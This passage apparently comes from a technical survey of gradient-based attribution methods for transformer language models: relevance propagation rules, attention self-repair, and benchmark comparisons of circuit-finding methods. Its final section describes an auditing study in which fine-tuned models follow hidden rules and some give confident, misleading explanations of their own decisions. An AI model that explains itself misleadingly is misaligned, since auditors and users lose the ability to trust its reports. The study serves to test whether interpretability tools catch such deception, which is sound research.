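Layer-wise relevance propagation began as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels of an image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output neuron a score, its relevance, equal to the output. It divides this among the neurons that feed into it, they divide their shares among their own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The total must stay the same at every layer:

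f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (inputs)

This conservation rule resembles the completeness property of integrated gradients, but it applies at every layer and divides up the output itself instead of the output's change from a baseline.

Many divisions satisfy the conservation rule, including bad ones. In the small network from the first section, y = 2·h1 − h2, the input (2, 1) gives h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 5, so the hidden activations contribute 6 and −1. Dividing the 5 in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions gives 4.29 to h1 and 0.71 to h2. The total is right, but h2 appears to raise the output when it actually lowers it. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful answer.

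They suggest dividing a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions it received. If a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik is its weight into neuron k, then i receives from k

R(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

and the relevance of i is the sum of what it receives. In the small network, this gives 6 to h1 and −1 to h2. The sum inside h1 is 2 + 1, so its 6 splits into 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. The sum inside h2 is 2 − 1, so its −1 splits into −2 and +1. In total, x1 has a relevance of 2 and x2 a relevance of 3.

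The division can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 10 and −9.99, its inputs would have relevances of 1,000 and −999. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this.

### Relevance as a gradient with constants

The scores of 2 and 3 are exactly those of gradient times input. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a coefficient, R_k = a_k·c_k. Let z_k be the weighted sum that enters neuron k, so that a_k is the activation function applied to z_k. If we count any bias as one more contribution to z_k, the proportional rule becomes

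c_i = Σ_k w_ik · (a_k / z_k) · c_k

The ordinary backward pass computes

g_i = Σ_k w_ik · (slope of the activation function at z_k) · g_k

The two formulas differ only in the middle factor. For a ReLU, a/z and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so in a ReLU network the basic form of relevance propagation is the same as gradient times input.

The gradient and the ratio a/z differ for the smoother activation functions in language models. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU reaches its minimum near z = −0.75, so the gradient there is almost 0, and so is gradient times input. But the neuron's output is −0.17, and setting z to 0 would raise it to 0. The ratio a/z is Φ(−0.75) = 0.23, and multiplying it by z gives the correct value, −0.17. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin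 to the current point, whereas the gradient is the slope of the tangent. DeepLIFT uses the same kind of ratio, measured from a reference input.

The programmer can do this with a small code change, writing GELU as z times Φ(z) and telling the software to treat Φ(z) as a constant when it computes gradients. The forward pass stays the same. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule, because the relevance of a neuron's output passes unchanged to its input.

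One backward pass with the changed rules gives a coefficient for every activation in the network, just as an ordinary backward pass gives a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) scores each input to a forecasting model by multiplying it by its coefficient. The coefficients can also replace the intermediate gradients in attribution patching.

### Rules for the parts of a transformer

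Transformers contain several operations that the 2015 rule doesn't cover well. Three methods deal with them in overlapping ways. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method of the same name, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

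All three treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which Nanda had also suggested for the residual stream. Suppose normalisation rescales the vector (3, 4) to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the first entry. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. The scores add up to 0 for every vector because changing its length doesn't change the output. With the divisor fixed at 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0) and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. According to Achtibat and colleagues, over 99% of the relevance disappears at a normalisation layer with common settings if the divisor is not fixed.

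Products need a different correction. In many recent models, the MLP block multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so that one acts as a gate for the other. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. If both factors depend on the same earlier activation, the gradient counts its contribution twice. Edin and colleagues give the example of X = 3, a query of 4·X = 12 and a key of 5·X = 15. Their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180, but gradient times input predicts a fall of

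3 · (4·15 + 12·5) = 360

The fix is to halve the gradient at each product. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from Shapley values, which give each factor an equal share of the product when the baseline is zero.

Halving underestimates the effect of a component that affects only the query. Lowering the query from 12 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the halved estimate is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Halving also fails for small changes. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 12, while the halved gradient predicts 6. So the rule suits comparisons with zero better than comparisons with a similar prompt.

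The methods differ most in how they handle the softmax that produces the attention weights. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the values. It assigns no relevance to a component that matters only because it directs a head's attention. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax using its ordinary gradient at the current scores, but this breaks conservation. For example, if all keys have equal scores, the relevance that reaches the scores sums to zero, however much reached the weights. *HiLRP* (2026) measured how much relevance is lost in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constants kept 82%. But on one of the models, AttnLRP's rule located objects better.

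| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP, as tested | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divisor constant | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Activation function | Ratio a/z constant | Ratio a/z constant | Ordinary gradient |
| Gate in the MLP block | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Products inside attention | Halved | Ordinary gradient | Halved |
| Softmax | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Gradient of a softer softmax |

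### The experiments on AttnLRP and RelP

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing tokens in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. A larger area between the two output curves means that the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. When the language model LLaMA 2 7B predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, the area was 0.18 for gradient times input, 4.05 for integrated gradients, 7.85 for CP-LRP and 10.93 for AttnLRP. A simpler method that combines attention weights with their gradients reached 9.79. On the vision transformer, CP-LRP scored 6.06 and AttnLRP 6.19, so the choice of softmax rule hardly mattered. Both used a rule for linear layers that emphasises positive contributions. Without that rule, CP-LRP scored 2.53.

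AttnLRP's results are for input tokens, although it also scores neurons. RelP applies similar rules to internal components. It uses the attribution patching formula, with the modified coefficients in place of the gradients:

score = (change in activation) · (coefficient from the modified backward pass)

It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who include Nanda, compared it with real patches on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts in eight models. The table shows correlations with the effects of activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

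| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. It was mostly smaller for attention outputs, which fits with RelP having no special rule inside attention.

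These correlations come from one simple task, and a correlation can be high even if every score is half its true size. A few badly estimated components can also lower a correlation a lot, so 0.01 for GPT-2 Large need not mean that attribution patching is wrong about most MLP outputs. For Qwen2 7B, the largest model, even the RelP scores account for less than 40% of the variation in patching effects.

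Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for sparse feature circuits that handle verb agreement, using 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, though RelP needs only one backward pass. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

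### Attention self-repair

GIM addresses an error that a better estimate of each patch would not fix. Suppose that an attention head gives three keys the weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two belong to two mentions of "Mary", and each unit of attention on either of them raises the logit for "Mary" by 1. Attention to the third has no effect. The head therefore contributes

0.49·1 + 0.49·1 + 0.02·0 = 0.98

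If we remove the first key, the softmax divides its weight among the other keys in proportion to their existing weights. The second key's weight rises to 0.49/0.51 = 0.96, so the head contributes 0.96 and the output falls by only about 0.02. The same happens if we remove only the second key. If we remove both, all the attention goes to the third key and the output falls by 0.98. If we tested keys one at a time, we would conclude that neither mention of "Mary" matters much.

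The gradient is misleading in the same way. A small rise in the first attention score raises the first weight at a rate of 0.49·(1 − 0.49) = 0.2499. It also lowers the second at a rate of 0.49·0.49 = 0.2401, and the third at a rate of 0.0098. Weighting these rates by their effects on the output gives

0.2499·1 − 0.2401·1 − 0.0098·0 = 0.0098

which is 0.49·(1 − 0.98). The gain from attending more to one "Mary" almost cancels the loss from attending less to the other.

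Edin and colleagues call this compensation between keys attention self-repair, and prove that it makes the gradients for the keys' scores small. If s_k is the weight on key k and g_k is the effect of that weight on the output, the gradient for score j is

∂y/∂(score j) = s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

Two keys with the same effect contribute nothing to this sum. If all keys with weights above some small ε have the same effect, only the keys with weights of ε or less contribute. The gradient is then at most ε · s_j times the sum of their differences |g_j − g_k|. In the example, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 0.02·0.49·1 = 0.0098, which equals the gradient.

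AtP* corrects a different problem, saturation, in which patching one key can have a large effect that the gradient misses. In the example, the true effect of patching one key is small, so recomputing its attention weight exactly, as AtP* does, still gives a small score. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers. If either had held his fire, the prisoner would still have died, but it would be odd to conclude that neither was responsible.

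### A softer softmax in the backward pass

GIM leaves the model's real attention weights unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax, and uses the new weights in the gradient formula. Dividing the scores by 2 amounts to taking the square root of each weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the gradient for the first score becomes

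0.454 · 0.092 = 0.042

which is over four times the original 0.0098. The third key now has enough weight for its difference from the others to count.

To see what this does to a prediction, suppose that the first score falls by 3.2, which brings it level with the third, or that the first two both fall by 3.2:

| Change | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
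| First score falls | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| First and second scores fall | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.27 |

(A full derivative of the softer softmax would also divide by the temperature, which would halve the last column.) The repaired gradient is much more accurate for the joint change but much less accurate for the single one, so it estimates a different effect from activation patching of a single key.

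Edin and colleagues assumed that a perturbation always changes all the interacting attention scores together, an assumption they call naive. It is plausible for a component that affects the query, because the query enters every score, but less plausible for one that affects a single key. They chose the temperature by testing Gemma 2 2B on two datasets, but the best value varies between models and datasets, and very high temperatures make the results worse.

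### GIM's experiments

To find out whether self-repair occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues took the most important 1% of attention weights and looked for cases where all keys with weights above 0.01 had nearly the same effect on the output. They found such cases in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The softer softmax estimated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

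Using GIM's gradients in edge attribution patching to find circuits raised the average score on a benchmark of circuit performance from 0.93 to 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. The tests covered tasks with names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. On a second measure, which doesn't distinguish components that help the right answer from those that hurt it, GIM only matched EAP-IG.

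They also scored input tokens with seven models on six datasets, and removed GIM's changes one at a time in five of the models. These are the averages over those five models for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. The first column is the average fall in output as they replaced tokens starting with the highest-scoring, so higher is better. The second column is the average fall when they started with the lowest-scoring, so lower is better.

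| Version | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Without the softer softmax | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Without the constant divisor | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Without halving at products | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two older rules. Removing the softer softmax lowers the average in the first column by no more than 0.03 on any of the six datasets. On the second measure, the softer softmax helps on three datasets and makes almost no difference on the others. So self-repair seems to be common, but correcting for it adds little to the token scores. The correction may matter more for circuits, because the components being scored then include the keys and queries that determine a head's attention, but Edin and colleagues removed the changes individually only in the token experiments.

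### When the gradient is no longer a derivative

A modified gradient no longer predicts the effect of a small change exactly. If we only hold factors constant, it is still the exact gradient of a simpler network, which has the same output at this input but keeps its divisors and activation ratios fixed. The softer softmax departs further from the true gradient because it uses attention weights that the model never had.

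Modified rules can also make the scores depend on how someone wrote the program. Suppose y = x1·x2·x3 and all three inputs equal 1. If the program multiplies x1 by x2 first, the halving rule gives x3 a score of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2 instead. Both programs compute the same function, so the rule violates the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues required.

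Some modified rules lose information about the output as well. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that, for several of them, the backward pass becomes almost independent of its starting point as it crosses more layers. A rule that keeps only positive contributions multiplies the signal by matrices without negative entries. Suppose that each layer multiplies it by

[2 1]
[1 2]

After three layers, a signal that started as (1, 0) for one class is (14, 13), and one that started as (0, 1) for another class is (13, 14), so the two maps look nearly identical. DeepLIFT doesn't have this problem, and neither does the proportional rule of Bach and colleagues, which keeps the signs of the weights. The rules in the earlier table also keep the signs, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It is more of a concern for the rule that emphasises positive contributions, which produced most of the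 improvement on the vision transformer.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) makes a broader criticism of relevance propagation in image classifiers. The same neurons receive non-zero relevance whichever class we explain, and the paper concludes from this that the explanations don't depend on the class. This argument seems too strong. The amount and sign of each neuron's relevance can still differ between classes, and the argument would apply equally to ordinary gradients in a ReLU network.

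The best reply to these objections is that a true derivative isn't necessarily a useful score, because researchers usually want to know the effect of a large change. RelP ignores how normalisation responds, which is an error for small changes, yet its estimates are closer to the results of real patches than the exact gradient's are. Arora and colleagues describe AttnLRP, GIM and RelP as gradient times input with manual changes, and test such scores by intervening on the model. This is the right kind of test, because a score can have a conserved total or a plausible derivation and still not predict anything.

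But the intervention used to test a method has to match the question. In the three-key example, GIM's softer softmax would do badly if tested by patching one component at a time, but well if tested by removing both keys together. Modified rules also give researchers more to choose than an ordinary gradient does, including a rule for each operation and a temperature. If researchers make these choices using the same models and tasks they report, good results may partly reflect the choices, so results on new models and tasks are stronger evidence.

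## How the simple methods score against each other

The experiments so far used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing their results can't show which method is best. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Arora and colleagues later ran most of the gradient methods on it as baselines for the learned scores in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

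### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The relevant part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the components a model needs for a task. It uses four open models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Sentences of the John and Mary type | All four |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama |
| Colours | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | All except GPT-2 Small |
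| Science | Grade-school multiple-choice questions | Gemma and Llama on easy ones, Llama on hard ones |

With addition and subtraction counted separately, there are twelve task-model pairs. In most of the missing pairs, the model can't do the task, so there is no mechanism to find. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets only 6% of the colour questions right.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues require this because the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaced a name with a random one, the circuit would have to distinguish the right name from a random name instead of from the other name in the sentence.

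A method gives each component a score, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the highest-scoring 0.1% of components and give all the others their activations from the counterfactual prompt.
2. Measure faithfulness by the logit difference, on a scale from 0 (no components kept) to 1 (the full model).
3. Repeat this for 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the components.
4. Plot faithfulness against the share of components and compute the area under the curve.

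Mueller and colleagues call this area the integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR. With f for faithfulness and p for the share of components, it is

CPR = Σᵢ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) · (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁)/2

A random ordering scores about 0.25. Its circuits do nothing useful until they contain nearly all the components, so faithfulness is still about 0 at 50% of the components and reaches 1 at 100%. The area under the curve between those two points is 0.5 · (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. An ordering that matched the full model at every circuit size would score 1. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer has a larger logit difference than the full model.

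The benchmark therefore has a second measure, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The best score is 0, and CMD penalizes a circuit that outperforms the model as much as one that falls short by the same amount. CPR is suited to finding what helps the model get the answer right, while CMD is suited to finding everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

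### Two flaws of CPR

Arora and colleagues point out two problems with CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for failure at others. The area is also computed on a linear scale, although the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the components, and less than 1% of it lies below a circuit size of 1%, so the small circuits that people usually search for barely affect the score.

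Suppose that ordering A finds a fully faithful circuit at every size, whereas ordering B's circuits are useless until they contain 20% of the components and then overshoot:

| | Ordering A | Ordering B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness from 0.1% to 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness at 20% and 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Faithfulness at 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0 | 0.75 |
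| Compactness (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

By CPR, B wins easily. Compactness is the measure that Arora and colleagues add to correct this. It replaces faithfulness with the share of examples in which the circuit gives the right token a higher logit than the counterfactual token, so it can't exceed 1. It then averages this share over the logarithm of circuit size:

Compactness = Σᵢ (log pᵢ₊₁ − log pᵢ) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (log p_max − log p_min)

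where s is the share of examples. Circuits with up to 1% of the components now account for a third of the score. An ordering that fails at every size except 100% gets about 0.05. It doesn't get half marks for guessing, because a model full of counterfactual activations reliably prefers the counterfactual answer.

Compactness can miss useful components, because the share of right answers doesn't change when a component moves the logit difference most of the way to zero but not past it. Neither measure is good enough alone, so the tables below give both.

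### Scores for attention heads and MLP blocks

These are averages over the twelve pairs, on the benchmark's validation set, when each component is a whole attention head or MLP block:

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 1 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
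| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 5 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 | 0.42 |

The five best methods are practically tied on CPR. The methods that average the gradient do slightly better on compactness than those with modified backward rules. The pattern is the same on the test set. Learned scores, covered in the next section, do better still.

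Expected gradients seems to give the best results for the compute it uses. With one backward pass per example, it matches 30-step integrated gradients, at least for rankings that cover a whole task.

Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 10 makes a large difference, with no further change at 30. For names on Qwen, the score rises from 0.25 at 5 steps, which is no better than random, to 1.37 at 10. Researchers who use 5 steps by default because of the results for edges may therefore get poor rankings of heads and blocks.

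Conductance and the common shortcut for integrated gradients score almost the same. Arora and colleagues conclude that activations in these models change fairly evenly along the path, so the shortcut does no harm here.

Among the modified rules, halving the gradient at the products inside attention raises CPR the most. Arora and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants in their main version of RelP, which scores 0.72. Using the ordinary gradient there, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did, raises the score to 0.85. AttnLRP differs from this second version only in the halving, and scores 1.32. GIM also halves the gradient at these products. Its softer softmax and its ordinary gradient for activation functions make no visible difference to the average.

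Arora and colleagues also tried a softmax rule that conserves relevance, together with halving at the products, but this combination scored only 0.56. Relevance propagation was founded on the principle of conservation, yet a rule that violates it works much better on this test.

### Why gradient times input scores so badly

Gradient times input gets exactly 0.25 on four of the twelve pairs: names on GPT-2 Small, Qwen and Gemma, and colours on Qwen. But it gets 1.22 on easy science questions with Gemma. It tends to either fail completely or do reasonably well, which suggests that a few large errors cause the failures.

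A score of 0.25 means that the circuit fails even with half of all components in place. This can happen when the method gives an indispensable component a strongly negative score, so that it joins the circuit last. The misranked components are probably MLP blocks. When Arora and colleagues compared the rankings with their own learned one, those from the weak gradient methods differed from it on MLP blocks but not on attention heads. Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable for the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small.

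The same results list attribution patching (AtP) and its repaired version, AtP*, separately from gradient times input. Arora and colleagues define attribution patching as another name for gradient times input, so it is puzzling that AtP averages 0.87 and gradient times input averages 0.49 over the ten pairs that have both scores.

The most likely explanation is that the AtP rows rank components by the absolute size of their scores. In that case, an important component with the wrong sign still comes near the top. Components that work against the right answer also enter the circuit early, so the circuit should rarely outperform the full model. AtP's scores fit this, since they all lie between 0.77 and 0.95. This is an inference from the numbers, and the two rows might also differ in another way, such as the prompt at which the gradient is taken. But if it is right, the gradients are better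 than 0.46 suggests, and ranking by absolute value improves results without extra computation for anyone who doesn't need to separate helpful components from harmful ones. On compactness, AtP averages 0.41 over those ten pairs, close to AttnLRP's 0.44.

AtP and AtP* have the same average CPR, 0.87, on the eight pairs where both have a score. This is not very surprising, because AtP*'s attention repair applies to queries and keys, while this test scores the output of each head. Its other repair matters less when scores are averaged over many prompts.

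### From whole blocks to single neurons

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark with four verb-agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks (addition, and calculations with months, weekdays and hours), all on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored heads and blocks on these tasks, and then each MLP neuron at each token. Averaging their test results over the four tasks in each group gives:

| Components | Method | Arithmetic: CPR | Arithmetic: compactness | Verbs: CPR | Verbs: compactness |
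|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Heads and blocks | AttnLRP | 1.01 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Neurons | Gradient times input | 1.21 | 0.34 | 1.77 | 0.62 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 1.13 | 0.52 | 1.81 | 0.68 |
| Neurons | AttnLRP | 1.34 | 0.44 | 1.92 | 0.65 |

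On arithmetic with whole blocks, gradient times input does slightly worse than a random ordering, which scores about 0.18. With single neurons, gradient times input does slightly better than integrated gradients on CPR.

Scoring neurons uses the same gradients as scoring blocks. A block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, so scoring neurons adds detail but doesn't correct any error. Ranking neurons probably works better because a neuron with a bad score no longer affects the ranking of the rest of its block. Suppose a block contains three neurons whose true effects are 5, 3 and 4, and the gradient estimates them as 5, 3 and −9. The block's score is −1, so the whole block goes to the bottom of the list. If we rank neurons instead, two of the three are placed correctly.

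The problem still shows in the compactness scores. On arithmetic, gradient times input scores 0.34 on neurons, against 0.52 for integrated gradients. Gradient times input finds enough of the right neurons to do well with large circuits, but a small circuit needs the best neurons at the top of the list, and integrated gradients is clearly better at putting them there.

### Why patching one component at a time is not the best ranking

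Activation patching measures the quantity that attribution patching only estimates, but it scored below expected gradients on both CPR and compactness when Arora and colleagues inserted the counterfactual activation of one head or block at a time into the clean run. The resulting rankings had an average CPR of about 1.15 and a compactness of 0.41, even though the method took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task. Restoring one clean activation at a time in the counterfactual run did hardly better than chance, with a CPR of about 0.28.

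The cause is a mismatch between the two interventions. Activation patching changes one component and leaves the others alone, while the benchmark changes everything outside the circuit at once. Take three heads whose activations are all 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, with the output

y = 3·(1 − relu(1 − A − B)) + 0.5·C

Either A or B is enough to produce the main effect of 3, and C adds 0.5, so y is 3.5 on the clean prompt. Replacing only A or only B doesn't change y, because the other still produces the full effect. Replacing C lowers y by 0.5. Activation patching therefore ranks C first, but a circuit that contains only C has a faithfulness of 0.5/3.5 = 0.14.

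Integrated gradients moves all three heads together along the path from the counterfactual to the clean prompt. The gradient for A and B is 3 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so A and B each score 1.5, while C scores 0.5. A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 3/3.5 = 0.86. The plain gradient on the clean prompt is 0 for both A and B, so it gives the same wrong result as patching.

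Restoring one clean activation at a time fails when the model needs several components together. All these tasks probably require that, which would explain why this version of patching scores so close to chance.

Mueller and colleagues found the same thing for edges. On the names task, exact patching of each edge had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. On Qwen it scored 0.49 on the same task, whereas edge attribution patching scored 0.15 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether each method ranks the circuit's edges above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, exact patching scored 0.28, and the gradient methods that used counterfactual prompts scored 0.71 to 0.81.

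They suggest two reasons why exact patching was not the best. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it treats every edge independently. But they acknowledge that independence can't be the full explanation, because a mask-learning method that considers many edges together was not the best either.

Patching is still the right way to find out what happens when one head changes. But a method that predicts the effects of single patches more accurately, as RelP and AtP* were designed to do, won't necessarily find better circuits.

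### Edges need fewer steps

The choice of gradient method matters less for edges than for whole components. Arora and colleagues report a CPR of 1.56 for EAP-IG with 5 steps, 1.61 for EAP-IG with 10 steps, and 1.59 for expected gradients. Even the plain gradient does well by CMD. The figures that Mueller and colleagues report for eleven combinations of task and model average 0.08 for edge attribution patching and 0.07 for EAP-IG, while a random ordering gets about 0.7. Averaging the gradient helps most on a few combinations, such as the names task on Qwen, but the plain gradient is better on some others, such as the colour questions on Llama.

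When the same researchers scored whole heads and blocks, the average CMD was 0.39 for the plain gradient and 0.32 for integrated gradients. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark measures size by counting all of an included component's outgoing edges, most of which may be irrelevant to the task.

A method is also at a disadvantage if it estimates the effect of a different swap from the one the evaluation uses. The evaluation swaps in counterfactual activations. For names on GPT-2 Small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of that swap, but 0.29 when it estimated the effect of swapping in average activations.

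The ranking can still be improved without changing the gradient. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on this benchmark, found that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable both worked particularly well.

### Small circuits of neurons

A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a circuit helps us understand a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether gradient scores can find circuits of single neurons that are small enough to study. Many researchers train sparse autoencoders first because they assume gradient scores can't do this.

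The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the verb-agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues, in which "The secretaries near the cars" is paired with "The secretary near the cars", for example. For each of four sentence types, the researchers scored all components on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They measured both faithfulness and completeness, which they tested by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model could no longer do the task. This is different from the axiom called completeness.

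The researchers made two changes to earlier practice. The first was to treat the values just after an MLP block's nonlinear function as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the block's output vector, but the block's final matrix has already mixed the neurons together by then. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The earlier choice may explain why neurons did so much worse than autoencoder features on Pythia-70M.

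The second change replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons performed as well as autoencoder features. The main findings also held when the researchers used zero as each neuron's baseline instead of using counterfactual prompts.

If this result generalizes, it saves a good deal of work, because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error to account for. The study also found a circuit for questions that require a hidden intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a faithfulness score is, because they had to know what the neurons represented to change the answer on purpose.

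The finding that RelP beats integrated gradients is less secure. Arora, Wu and colleagues report that RelP is also the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but a later comparison by the same lead author puts it far below integrated gradients with 10 steps. The level of detail may be part of the reason, since methods that fail on whole blocks can work on neurons. In the later neuron results, though, AttnLRP, which is closely related to RelP, is ahead of integrated gradients on CPR but behind it on compactness. The earlier paper also replaces the components outside the circuit with averages, while the later one uses counterfactual activations.

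### Can an auditor predict a hidden rule?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness more directly, by checking whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict what a model will do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to apply a secret rule. The model reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour, year and horsepower, and answers yes or no. The rule is a decision tree that uses only one to four of the fields.

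One group of models learned only to answer, a second learned to add a truthful explanation, and a third learned to add a confident explanation that cites the wrong fields. This design addresses a common problem with such tests, because if an auditor can find the rule by asking the model, a tool may seem to help without giving any information about the model's internals.

The auditor was itself a language model. It saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a second language model applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how many of the model's answers it predicted correctly, in percent:

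| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Input gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP score for each field | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

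(The logit lens converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing computes attributions between learned features that stand in for the MLP blocks.)

Asking the model to explain itself works best when the explanation is truthful. Otherwise, only the gradient methods help consistently. In the groups without a truthful explanation, they gain between 2.6 and 4.7 points, each with a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

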